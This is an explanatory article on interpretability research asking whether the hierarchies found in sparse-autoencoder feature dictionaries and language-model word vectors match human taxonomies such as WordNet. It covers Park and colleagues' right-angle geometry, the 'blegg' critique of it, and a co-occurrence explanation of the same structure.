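# Do the concept hierarchies found inside AI models match human taxonomies?

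## What are a feature dictionary and a human taxonomy?

Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside an AI model represent. One of its most common methods breaks a model's internal state into a large set of learned pieces, called a feature dictionary. Many of these pieces seem to correspond to concepts that a person would recognise, and some of those concepts are more general than others. People have long ordered their own concepts by generality, with poodle under dog and dog under animal, and have recorded these taxonomies in biology books, thesauruses and, more recently, computer databases. Researchers can test whether the two kinds of ordering match.

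### Activations as sums of directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation, which often has several thousand entries. One can picture the activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

Feature dictionaries rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. The further an activation reaches in the "dog" direction, the more strongly the concept is present. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) combine this with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model can represent more concepts than its activation has entries by using directions that are almost perpendicular. A space has only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has dimensions,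 but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. The drawback, as Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) note in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, is interference, meaning that an activation along one direction also registers faintly along others.

If both hypotheses hold, each activation is a mixture of a few ingredients from a long list, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to undo the mixing. It rebuilds the activation x as

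x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a constant offset, each dᵢ is a learned direction, and each coefficient fᵢ is a number, zero or greater, for how much of that direction the activation contains. There are many more directions (m) than entries in x. The directions together make up the feature dictionary, and each learned unit, consisting of a direction and its coefficient, is called a latent. In an invented example, the sum for the word "poodle" in a report of a dog show might contain 5 units of a dog direction, 3 of a poodle direction and 2 of a competition direction, with every other coefficient at zero.

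The encoder, the first half of the network, computes the coefficients:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

It multiplies the activation by learned weights wᵢ, adds a learned constant cᵢ, and replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then forms the sum above. During training, the weights, constants and directions all shift so as to make the following quantity small on average, where x̂ is the rebuilt activation:

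‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖)

The left-hand part grows as the reconstruction gets worse. The part in brackets grows with the total amount of latent activity, and λ sets its weight, so training favors rebuilding the activation from few latents. Templeton and colleagues train their SAEs this way, while some other SAEs fix the number of latents that may be active at once. No term in the formula concerns meaning, and nobody gives the network a list of concepts or tells it that dogs are animals.

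Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in March 2024. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A concept could well be in the remaining variance, up to about a third of the total, that the dictionary doesn't capture. The rarer a concept was in text, the larger the dictionary had to be to include a latent for it, so a dictionary with a latent for dog but none for poodle may just be too small. A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily use all its latents, since about 65% of those in the largest one stayed inactive throughout a sample of ten million tokens.

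### How a latent gets its name

After training, a latent has a number but no name. To name it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, rank the passages by how strongly the latent activates on them, and read the top ones. The examples that Templeton and colleagues print come from the top 20. For one latent, these are all about the Golden Gate Bridge, so the label is hard to dispute. Another is labeled "transit infrastructure", based on passages about a rail bridge, a tunnel under San Francisco Bay and an aqueduct. "Crossings" would fit those passages about as well. How general a latent looks, and so where it would go in a hierarchy, depends partly on the label the researcher chose.

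The passages that activate a latent most strongly are also a skewed sample of everything that activates it. A latent labelled "dog" on the basis of its top 20 passages might fire weakly on wolves and foxes too. To guard against this, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each proposed label fitted the text at many tokens, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They also changed the values of latents by hand and checked whether the model's output changed to match the label.

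Researchers use the word "feature" in different ways. Templeton and colleagues call the learned units "features", while Bolik and colleagues use "feature" for a true concept on which the model operates and "latent" for a learned direction that may encode it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), counts a unit as an "interpretable feature" only if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Many latents will not meet this standard, so it is useful to distinguish latents from concepts. A dog latent is a candidate for the concept dog, and the evidence for that match can be good or bad. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, an SAE does not reveal a unique feature basis, and the order of its latents is arbitrary. An ordinary feature dictionary is thus a flat list, and researchers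 have to find any hierarchy in it or build one in.

### Taxonomies, WordNet and ImageNet

*Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) defines a taxonomy as a system that relates categories by class inclusion, meaning that one category contains all the members of another. The relation "is a kind of" runs one way, since all dogs are animals but many animals are not dogs. It also carries across levels, so if poodles are dogs and dogs are animals, poodles are animals.

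On that definition, each category sits directly inside one larger category, so the diagram is a tree, in which every child has a single parent. In real vocabularies, a child can have more than one parent. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of a piano, which is both a musical instrument and a piece of furniture. A diagram that allows this is called a directed acyclic graph. Its links still run from general to specific and never loop back, but branches can rejoin lower down. In either kind of diagram, path distance measures how far apart two concepts are by counting the links on the shortest route between them. Oak and maple are two links apart if both are directly under the category "tree".

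Much of this research uses WordNet as its standard of comparison. WordNet is a lexical database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began in 1985. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of words that share a meaning, such as "board" and "plank". One noun synset belongs under another if native English speakers accept a sentence of the form "An x is a kind of y", so each link depends on speakers' judgment. The lower synset, called the child, inherits the properties of the higher one, its parent. Someone who hears that Rex is a collie can therefore infer that Rex is an animal and has hair. By 1995, the database held more than 90,000 word senses, and most nouns had just one parent (Miller, 1995, *WordNet*).

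Path distance in WordNet needs some care because a link among the mammals and a link among the professions don't mark equal differences in meaning. Miller and colleagues count eight links from Shetland pony up to animal, passing through equid and odd-toed ungulate, and most of those levels are technical terms that few speakers use. Televangelist is only five links below person, yet that is one of the deepest chains in its part of the database. The lexicographers also added some nodes to keep inherited features accurate. For example, they created a synset for "wheeled vehicle" because sleds would otherwise have inherited wheels from vehicle.

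ImageNet, released in 2009, is a collection of labelled photographs that takes its categories from WordNet's nouns and keeps the links between them. Its best-known subset has 1,000 classes, none of which is a broader category containing another. An image model trained on that subset gets labels for many breeds of dog but never the label "dog" or "animal". If the model still groups the breeds together internally, the grouping did not come directly from a label, and researchers can check it against WordNet's broader categories.

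### The basic level and typicality

People do not treat all levels of a taxonomy alike, though its structure gives none of them special status. Rosch and colleagues asked 200 students to list the attributes of objects, using 90 names from nine taxonomies, including furniture, tools, birds and trees. The names came from three levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. The students listed very few attributes for furniture, many more for chair, and hardly any extra for kitchen chair. The middle level was also the most general at which people use the objects with similar body movements, the objects have similar outlines, and people can still recognise an average of those outlines. Rosch and colleagues called this the basic level. Medin and Waxman's *Conceptual organization* puts it at dog in the chain from animal to poodle.

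People also judge some members of a category to be better examples than others, such as a robin rather than a penguin for birds. Rosch's *Principles of Categorization* reports that people agree overwhelmingly in these judgements of typicality, even for categories whose boundaries they dispute. People are also quicker to confirm that a typical member belongs to its category. More typical members tend to share more attributes with the rest of their category and fewer with contrasting categories. Rosch calls talk of "the prototype" of a category "a convenient grammatical fiction", since the findings concern degrees of typicality and do not show that people store one ideal bird.

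A graph of set inclusions doesn't record typicality, so the link from ostrich to bird is the same as the link from robin to bird. The makers of WordNet knew that many psychologists had concluded from the reaction-time results that memory for nouns does not work by inheritance. They kept the hierarchy anyway because they thought reaction times may reflect how people use words rather than what the words mean. Typicality is therefore a separate standard of comparison, with its own data. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gathered three classic sets of typicality ratings, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, to compare them with language models.

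### Which human taxonomy?

The word "animal" covers different things in different taxonomies. In biology it includes people, birds and sponges. In the 1993 version of WordNet, person and animal are separate categories under living thing. Everyday usage is narrower still, and Rosch and colleagues left animal out of their nine taxonomies partly because English speakers so often use it to mean mammal. A latent that fires on dogs and horses but not on people or sparrows would be a decent animal latent by everyday usage. By the biological definition it would miss both people and sparrows, and by WordNet's it would miss only sparrows.

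Trees are the reverse case, an everyday category that science lacks. Miller and colleagues remark that botanists have little use for the lay term because many trees, such as pines, are gymnosperms and many others, such as oaks, are angiosperms. Pine and oak are close together in WordNet but far apart in botanical classification. Zoologists class the bat as a mammal, but the Itza' Maya of Guatemala group it with the birds. According to Shani and colleagues, the typicality ratings that Rosch published in 1973 also include it as an atypical bird.

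Anthropologists have roughly measured such differences by asking Menominee, other American and lowland Maya groups to sort local animals and plants into piles, then comparing the results with evolutionary taxonomy. The correlation averages about 0.75 at the level of kinds like oak and robin, and falls to about 0.5 when higher levels are included. Human taxonomies thus agree least about the more general concepts. It would be odd to expect a model to agree with any one of them much better than they agree with each other.

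Researchers also disagree about which level is basic. For living things, Rosch and colleagues expected it to be the level of oak and trout, but found it to be the level of tree and fish. Ethnobiologists, who study how different cultures classify plants and animals, put it at the level of oak. An experiment that Medin and Waxman describe makes one explanation less convincing, namely that Rosch's subjects, who were Berkeley students, knew little about nature. Students at Northwestern University, who knew no more about nature, were told that a kind of creature, such as the downy woodpecker, has a certain enzyme. They then judged how likely it was that all woodpeckers, all birds or all animals have it. Their confidence fell most between woodpeckers and birds, which makes woodpecker the privileged level. Itza' Maya villagers gave almost identical results. Atran, Estin and colleagues report the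 same agreement between Itza' Maya and people raised in Michigan. The students had, in effect, one basic level for listing attributes and another for drawing inferences, so the basic level depends on the task as well as the person.

Typicality also varies from person to person. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate 48 trees as examples of the category. The two groups ordered the trees differently, and neither group's best examples were simply the most average trees, which doesn't fit well with Rosch's account of typicality. The textbook chapter *The Elements of Cognition* reports that when people were asked the same borderline question twice, such as whether an olive is a fruit, they changed their answers up to 22% of the time. Any "human taxonomy" used to score a model is therefore one that a researcher has chosen, and a model that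 scores low against it may be closer to another.

### Three things called a hierarchy in a model

On the model's side, the word "hierarchy" covers three different things, and results about one often get quoted as if they were about another.

Sometimes "hierarchy" means an arrangement of vectors, which may be the directions in a feature dictionary or the model's own vectors for words. The question is then whether the vectors for animal, dog and poodle have some regular geometric relation. The simplest candidate is closeness, with poodle nearer to dog than to hammer. But closeness is symmetric, so it cannot show whether dog or poodle is the parent, and a geometric account of "is a kind of" needs something more.

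Some dictionaries are designed to have a hierarchy. An engineer can train a small block of latents to rebuild the activation by itself, and then a larger block that contains the small one, hoping that a latent for animal will end up in the small block and one for poodle among the later additions. In other designs, a high-level dictionary has several lower-level ones attached, so a latent for dog might lead to a group that includes poodle and beagle. These dictionaries have levels whatever they learn, so the latent above poodle could turn out to fire on curly hair instead of dogs.

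The third use concerns which latents fire together. If the latents for animal, dog and poodle followed set inclusion, every input that activates poodle would also activate dog and animal. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) measure this with a score, which is the share of inputs activating the child that also activate the parent. If dog fires on 1,000 images and animal fires on 950 of those, the score is 0.95. The share of inputs activating animal that also activate dog should be much lower, because animal also fires on cats and horses. The difference between the two shares shows which latent is the parent, which the angle between their vectors does not show.

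Firing together is still a looser relation than "is a kind of". Grandien and colleagues allow a child several parents, and they count tennis racket as a child of tennis because it is a more specific thing within the same subject. A racket is not a kind of tennis, so a dictionary that gets this pair right by their standard gains nothing from it when scored against WordNet. The three kinds of hierarchy can also fail to match within one dictionary. The animal latent may have the direction a geometric theory predicts and sit on the top level of a layered design, yet not fire on pictures of poodles because the poodle latent fires instead. This failure is known as feature absorption.

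## Does the geometry of a language model's word vectors mirror WordNet?

Closeness between two vectors cannot show which concept is the parent. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, propose a geometry that can, in which the step from a parent's vector to a child's vector is at a right angle to the parent's vector. They derive this from the way a language model scores its next word, and test it on 957 WordNet categories in Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. Critics replied that nonsense categories, and even an untrained model, show the same right angles. The critics are mostly correct about this, but some of the other tests do detect part of WordNet's structure.

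### How a model scores its next word

The final layer of a language model turns the text so far, x, into an activation λ(x). The model also holds a vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding vector. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 of these, each with 2,048 entries. The probability that the next token is y is

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′))

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. This function, the softmax, makes every score positive and makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one divides the probability of one token by that of another, the sums cancel. The logarithm of the ratio, known as the log-odds, is then just λ(x) · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)). So adding some vector v to the activation changes the log-odds of the two tokens by v · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), whatever the text was. The rest of the theory builds on this fact.

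A language model's predictions don't determine the angles between its word vectors, including which ones are perpendicular. Stretching all the word vectors tenfold along one axis and shrinking all the activations tenfold along the same axis changes the angle between the vectors for "dog" and "cat", but it doesn't change any dot product between an activation and a word vector, so the predictions stay the same. Anyone who wants to measure angles must therefore first choose one of these equivalent versions of the space.

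Park and colleagues choose the version in which concepts that can vary freely of each other are perpendicular. One can change "king" to "queen" without changing the language, or to the French "roi" without changing the sex, so the male–female direction should be at a right angle to the English–French direction. They call the dot product in this version the causal inner product. To estimate it, they whiten the word vectors, which means subtracting the average vector and then rescaling so that the vocabulary has equal variance in every direction and no correlation between directions:

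g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

Park and colleagues rescale the activations in the opposite way, which keeps the predictions the same. When they subtract the average but skip the rescaling, the right angles between parents and children disappear.

### Why a concept needs a length

Park and colleagues define the vector for "is an animal" by its effect on predictions. Adding it to an activation must make animal words more likely without affecting other concepts, including the relative odds of different animals. A vector that also favored dogs over cats would mix the concepts animal and dog. The group's earlier work represented a concept by the direction between paired words, such as "man" and "woman", but that doesn't work for animal because "dog" has no non-animal partner.

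Adding the animal vector v changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by v · (g(dog) − g(cat)). This requirement means the change must be zero, so "dog" and "cat" must have the same dot product with v. The same argument applies to every pair of animal words, and to every pair of words that aren't animals, such as "hammer" and "Tuesday". All animal words therefore have the same dot product with v, and all other words share a lower one, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. This is Theorem 4 of the paper. Taken literally, it rules out differences in typicality, because a penguin would be exactly as much a bird as a robin. Park and colleagues expect a trained model to satisfy the theorem only approximately, with some scatter around the two values that is small compared with the gap between them.

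The theorem also implies that all animal words reach equally far along the animal direction, and Park and colleagues use that distance as the length of the animal vector. Dividing a word's dot product with this vector by the vector's squared length should then give 1 for an animal word and 0 for any other word. An expression such as "mammal minus animal" also needs these lengths, because subtracting one vector from another requires both their lengths and their directions.

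A set of alternatives such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile becomes a shape with one vector at each corner, which Park and colleagues call a polytope. Three alternatives form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron if the model can set their probabilities freely. It couldn't do so if mammal, bird and fish lay on a single line, because moving along the line to make fish more likely would also change the odds of mammal against bird.

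### Four right angles

Theorem 8 of the paper states four relations between these vectors, assuming that the vectors exist.

| Relation | Perpendicular pair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | a parent, and the step from it to a child | animal, and mammal − animal |
| (b) | a parent, and the difference between two of its children | animal, and bird − mammal |
| (c) | the difference between two parents, and the difference between two children of one of them | animal − plant, and bird − mammal |
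| (d) | two successive steps down the hierarchy | mammal − animal, and dog − mammal |

Relation (a) can be explained by the dot product of mammal − animal with various words. It is zero for "hammer", which is neither a mammal nor an animal. It is negative for "trout", which has a positive dot product with animal and a zero dot product with mammal. It is higher for "dog" than for "trout". The vector mammal − animal therefore separates mammals from other animals. Adding the animal vector must not disturb a distinction among animals, so the two vectors are perpendicular under the causal inner product.

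Relation (b) comes from applying (a) twice. Animal is perpendicular to both bird − animal and mammal − animal, so it is also perpendicular to their difference, bird − mammal. For (c), the plant vector must not change the odds of birds against mammals either, because neither is a plant. Plant and animal are therefore both perpendicular to bird − mammal, and so is their difference, animal − plant.

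Relation (d) takes a line of algebra. Relation (a) means that a parent's dot product with any of its descendants equals the parent's own squared length. Multiplying out (mammal − animal) · (dog − mammal) gives

mammal · dog − mammal · mammal − animal · dog + animal · mammal

The first two terms both have the size of mammal's squared length, and the last two that of animal's, so everything cancels.

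The vector for dog is then the animal vector plus a step to mammal plus a step to dog, all at right angles. Each step makes the vector longer, so the parent in any pair is the shorter vector. Closeness can't show which concept is the parent, because it is the same in both directions. Park and colleagues point out that, in a feature dictionary, latents for animal, mammal and bird would point in strongly overlapping directions and might be hard to separate. They suggest that a dictionary might do better with latents for animal, mammal − animal and bird − animal.

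### The tests on Gemma and LLaMA-3

For each WordNet synset, Park and colleagues collect all the words below it in the hierarchy, so "dog" is on both the mammal list and the animal list. They add plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and keep the 593 noun and 364 verb synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. Their figures of mammals, birds and fish instead use lists that ChatGPT wrote and the researchers checked by hand. WordNet's categories just below animal include "chordate" and "invertebrate", which would have made the figures less intuitive.

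They estimate a category's vector from the mean m and the covariance C of the word vectors on its list:

u = C⁻¹m / ‖C⁻¹m‖, and the category vector is (u · m) u

This is a variant of linear discriminant analysis. Multiplying by C⁻¹ (in practice a pseudo-inverse) tilts the mean away from directions in which the listed words differ from one another. The factor u · m sets the length so that any words used for the estimate score exactly 1 on average. Evidence that a category has a vector must therefore come from words left out of the estimate.

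Park and colleagues fit each category's vector on 70% of its words and score the remaining 30%. For most categories, these held-out words score close to 1 on average, and random words from the vocabulary score close to 0. As a control, they keep the word lists but shuffle the vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might receive the vector for "Tuesday". The held-out words then also score close to 0.

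They test relation (a) by computing the cosine between each parent vector and the vector from that parent to its child. Across the noun hierarchy, the cosines are close to 0, so the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. Relation (d) holds about equally well. The results are similar for the verb hierarchy and for nouns in a larger model, LLaMA-3-8B.

Another test adds the difference between two parent vectors to the activation and measures how the log-odds between words change. On average, moving from plant toward animal raises the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1, while the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words change by only −0.06. But the reptile and mammal changes have a standard deviation of 1.2, and a change of that size multiplies or divides the odds between two words by more than three. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), a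 later paper by some of the same researchers, notes that constant log-odds between two words don't guarantee constant probabilities, since those also depend on every other word in the vocabulary.

Finally, Park and colleagues compare the cosine between each pair of category vectors with the categories' path distance in WordNet. Categories a few links apart, such as mammal and bird, have similar vectors. With shuffled word vectors, parent and child categories still have similar vectors, but the vectors of siblings such as mammal and bird become nearly perpendicular.

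### Bleggs and rubes

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), ran the published code on categories that should not show the geometry the theory predicts. Some of their lists sorted emotion words under headings such as joy, sadness and anger. Others were nonsense, including one that begins with toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. The nonsense categories also formed polytopes, and their plots had the same right angles as the plots for animals. The animal categories still formed polytopes when the researchers replaced Gemma's word vectors with random, untrained ones. They conclude that the findings are ["trivially true in high-dimensional spaces"](#).

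Golechha and colleagues start their explanation from the fact that two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between them typically has an absolute value of about 0.02. Whitening also tends to make word vectors more perpendicular, since it removes correlations across the vocabulary. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all its word vectors exactly perpendicular, and the researchers use a tiny example of this kind to show what would follow.

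Take a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Declare that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that d, e and f are "rubes". Then divide the bleggs further, so that a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". None of these words means anything. If each category's vector is the mean of its token vectors, then

blegg = (a + b + c)/3, rube = (d + e + f)/3, lant = a, nant = b

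The dot product of blegg with lant is 1/3, because only the a in blegg contributes. The dot product of blegg with itself is 3 × 1/9, which is also 1/3. Therefore

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

and relation (a) holds exactly. Relation (b) holds because blegg · (lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. Rube has no overlap with either lant or nant, so (blegg − rube) · (lant − nant) is also 0, as (c) requires. With a top category that contains all six tokens, (d) holds too.

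The post itself defines blegg as the sum a + b + c, and relation (a) fails under that definition. The dot product of blegg with lant is 1 and that of blegg with itself is 3, so their difference is −2 instead of 0. This error affects only the vector's length and doesn't weaken the objection. Park and colleagues' rule for lengths requires every blegg token to score 1 on the blegg vector, which the mean satisfies but the sum does not.

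The emotion lists are weaker evidence. Golechha and colleagues found that words for joy fall around zero on the sadness axis. They had expected negative values, since joy and sadness are opposites, but Theorem 4 predicts zero for every word that isn't a sadness word. The geometry therefore doesn't distinguish a concept's opposite from anything else outside the concept, which Golechha and colleagues count against it as a tool for steering models.

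In a comment on the critique, Park objected that the plot was made without estimating a vector for joy. With one, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and sadness − joy was 0.68, far from a right angle. This is also weak evidence, because two unrelated vectors of equal length would give 0 and 0.71. Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. The researchers added the shuffled and random-parent controls in a revised version of the paper.

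### What nested word lists produce on their own

The blegg result holds for any number of tokens. Suppose all word vectors are perpendicular with length 1, and a parent list has n words. The mean of the parent list has a squared length of 1/n, and its dot product with the mean of any shorter list drawn from it is also 1/n. Relation (a) therefore holds for every nested pair of lists, whether or not the lists make sense as categories. In an appendix, Park and colleagues derive the same result for random vectors, and their shuffled control confirms it. When they estimate the vectors from complete lists, the shuffled vectors show the right angle as well as the real ones do. So on complete lists, relation (a) is not evidence that Gemma represents WordNet's hierarchy.

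Several other results have the same weakness, including the similarity between parents and children in the path-distance comparison. When word vectors are perpendicular, the cosine between a parent's mean and a child's mean is the square root of the child's share of the parent's words. A child with a third of its parent's words therefore gets a cosine of 0.58, even if the words in both lists were picked at random.

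The log-odds test doesn't help much, because Park and colleagues run it on the same words they used to estimate the vectors. Bleggs and rubes pass it too. Adding blegg − rube to an activation raises the log-odds of a blegg token over a rube token by 2/3 and leaves the odds between two bleggs unchanged.

A reader's comment on the critique points out a similar problem with the plots of animals and mammals. The mammal words helped to define both axes, so they were bound to land in the corner where both values are high. The reader asks why anyone would expect the nonsense version to look different, and the question applies to both sides' plots.

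Polytopes are even easier to get. Any three points that aren't on one line form a triangle, and a few random points in 2,048 dimensions will almost never lie on one line. Park's reply emphasizes a stronger prediction, that the words of each category cluster at its corner of the shape, though Park adds that in practice they are slightly dispersed. Testing this prediction against nonsense categories would require words that weren't used to place the corners.

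As a control, Park and colleagues replace each parent with a randomly chosen category and find that the cosine is far from 0. This rules out the idea that everything in the test is perpendicular simply because the space is large, but it doesn't answer the objection. A random parent's list usually doesn't contain the child's words, so the control removes the nesting along with the meaning. The cosine between parent p and the difference c − p should then be strongly negative, because c − p contains the whole of p with a minus sign. It is about −0.71 if p and the child c are unrelated and equally long. Bleggs would show the same drop if lant were given a random parent. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) reproduces the near-right angles with vectors based only on how often words occur together, and its shuffled-parent baseline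 has the same limitation.

### What an invented taxonomy would lack

Park and colleagues' better answer is to break the nesting by drawing a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so that a child's sample contains words missing from its parent's. The cosine for relation (a) then stays close to 0 with the real vectors but falls to about −0.2 with the shuffled ones, which is roughly nine times the typical size of the cosine between two random directions in this space.

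The shuffled result of −0.2 is what one should expect from incomplete lists of unrelated words. For example, a parent might have 300 words and a child 100 of them, with all word vectors again assumed to be perpendicular with length 1. The samples have 210 and 70 words, and about 49 words are in both. The dot product of the two means is 49/(70 × 210), or 1/300, but the parent's squared length is now 1/210. The two no longer cancel, and the cosine is −0.19.

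Gemma's real vectors avoid this drop because the vectors for words in a WordNet category share a component. If that component is large, two different samples of animal words have almost the same mean, so leaving some words out changes it little. The held-out words are more direct evidence of a shared component. A vector fitted to some animal words also gives a high score to other animal words, which couldn't happen if the vectors were random or the category were an arbitrary list such as toaster, penguin and jelly. Whitening evens out the vocabulary as a whole, but particular words can still point in similar directions.

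These two tests show that the categories are real groups in Gemma's vector space, but they are weaker evidence about levels of the hierarchy. Suppose we call an arbitrary set of animals, such as dogs, wasps and salmon, "bleggs". The mean of their vectors would consist largely of whatever all animal words share. Held-out bleggs would therefore score far above random words, and relation (a) would be close to a right angle even on separate samples, although bleggs are not a recognised kind of animal. To rule this out for mammals, one would compare held-out mammal words with other animal words on the mammal vector. Park and colleagues instead compare the mammal words with random words from the whole vocabulary, few of which are animals.

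The similarity between siblings is better evidence about levels. Mammal and bird have few words in common, so nested lists can't make their vectors alike, and the similarity between siblings disappears in the shuffled control. In the six-token example, all four relations hold but lant and nant are exactly perpendicular, so the invented taxonomy lacks the sibling similarity found in Gemma. If this similarity declines steadily as the number of links between categories grows, the vectors carry information about WordNet's branches as well as its individual categories. It appears to in Park and colleagues' heat maps, but the paper gives no correlation coefficient, so it is hard to tell how closely the two structures agree. Path distance is also a rough standard because WordNet's links are so unequal.

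This evidence doesn't fit the exact theory well. Park and colleagues expect siblings to be similar because both contain the animal vector, but the blegg example shows that this doesn't follow from the four relations. Theorem 4 requires every bird word to score 0 on the mammal vector. If the bird vector is close to the mean of the bird words, as Park and colleagues say of their estimates in general, it should be nearly perpendicular to the mammal vector. But the observed similarity suggests that bird words score somewhat above 0 on the mammal vector. The clearest trace of WordNet in Gemma's word vectors may therefore be that related categories partly overlap, which departs from the exact theory.

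All of these tests concern single-token words and the last step of the model's computation. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looks at intermediate layers instead, and gives the example of Babe Ruth, a baseball player whose name takes more than one token. Golechha and colleagues raise a related problem for concepts such as sycophancy and truthfulness. The words "dog" and "trout" both name animals, but no list of single words has sycophancy in common in the same way, so it is unclear how to estimate a vector for sycophancy with this method.

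## Does the model use this hierarchy, or does it fall out of word statistics?

Park and colleagues derive their right angles from how a concept vector should affect the model's output. Nava and Wyart propose a simpler origin. Words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text, and this alone could produce much of the geometry in Gemma's word vectors. Whatever the hierarchy's origin, experiments that change a model's activations suggest that the model uses it to make predictions, though more in some subjects than in others.

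### From word counts to a tree

Nava and Wyart count how often two nouns appear within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, giving nearer pairs more weight. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of all these pairs that consists of words i and j, and let Pᵢ be the overall share of word i. If two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The measure of co-occurrence is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

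It is 0 for unrelated words, positive for words that turn up together more than chance would predict, and never above 2. On average, it falls steadily as the path distance in WordNet grows. "Tree", for instance, appears with "plant" more than with "organism". An exponential curve fits the averages well:

f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

where d is the path distance. Individual pairs vary around these averages, but the theory ignores the variation and gives every pair at distance d exactly the value f(d).

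The smallest example has seven words. Organism is at the top, with plant and animal below it. Flower and tree are under plant, and bird and fish are under animal. The curve gives 1.97 for a word with itself, then 0.57, 0.17, 0.05 and 0.01 for words one, two, three and four links apart. These values fill a seven-by-seven table, or matrix.

Word2vec is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in text. In effect, it breaks such a matrix down into its eigenvectors. An eigenvector gives each word a number, so that multiplying by the matrix rescales all the numbers by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. The larger the eigenvalue, the further the word vectors spread out in the corresponding direction.

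The vector that contrasts bird with fish is an eigenvector of the matrix. Its value is 1 for bird, −1 for fish and 0 for the other five words. Multiplying by the matrix replaces each word's value with a sum over all seven words, weighted by f. Bird's value becomes 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80, and fish's becomes −1.80. Animal is one link from both, so its value is 0.57 − 0.57 = 0. The other four words are also equally far from bird and fish, so their values are 0 too. The multiplication therefore scales the vector by 1.80, which is its eigenvalue. By symmetry, the vector that contrasts flower with tree has the same eigenvalue.

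For plant against animal, let plant have the value a, and flower and tree the value b. Animal, bird and fish have the same values with a minus sign, and organism has 0. Multiplying by the matrix gives

plant: 1.80a + 1.05b

flower: 0.52a + 2.11b

If a is 1.15 times b, both values grow by the same factor, 2.71, which is the eigenvalue. It is larger than 1.80 because words on the same side add to each other's values. For example, plant and tree both add to the value of flower, while bird and fish, four links away, subtract almost nothing from it.

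| Eigenvalue | What the direction separates |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | nothing, since all seven words have the same sign |
| 2.71 | plant, flower and tree from animal, bird and fish |
| 1.80 | bird from fish |
| 1.80 | flower from tree |
| 1.73 | organism from the four most specific words |

The last two directions are weaker, at 1.20 and 1.06. The vectors therefore separate plants from animals most strongly, then make finer distinctions. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for a full binary tree of any depth, as long as f is positive and decreases with distance. The main split of a taller subtree always has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of a shorter subtree. The proof assumes a symmetric tree, but WordNet's branches are irregular, so real word vectors can follow the pattern only roughly.

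### How well the prediction fits real vectors

To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 binary trees of 15 words from WordNet for each of the 21 top words that had enough descendants. For each tree, they compared the first k predicted eigenvectors with the first k eigenvectors of the real vectors' dot products. They compared whole sets rather than individual eigenvectors because noise easily mixes directions with equal or similar eigenvalues, such as 1.80 and 1.73 above. The overlap between the two sets is 1 if they span the same space, and k/15 on average if one is random.

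The vectors from word2vec and the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B both matched the prediction much better than vectors with shuffled labels. They also matched it better than a stricter control that shuffled each tree's 15 vectors only among the positions in that tree. This rules out the possibility that any 15 related words would match equally well, whatever their positions. The Gemma result is more informative because Gemma learned its vectors by predicting the next token, whereas the researchers computed the word2vec vectors directly from the co-occurrence matrix.

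The match was much weaker for activations in the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model. The researchers also left out ambiguous words, which a language model has to interpret from context. Their theory therefore works best for unambiguous words at the last step of the model's computation.

Nava and Wyart ran the harder version of Park and colleagues' right-angle test, which uses a separate sample of words for each category, on vectors calculated from only the curve f and the WordNet tree. The step from parent to child was still nearly at a right angle to the parent. Words left out of the estimate also scored higher on their own category than random words did, though with more scatter than in Gemma. The similarity between sibling categories also follows from f, which gives nearby words larger dot products.

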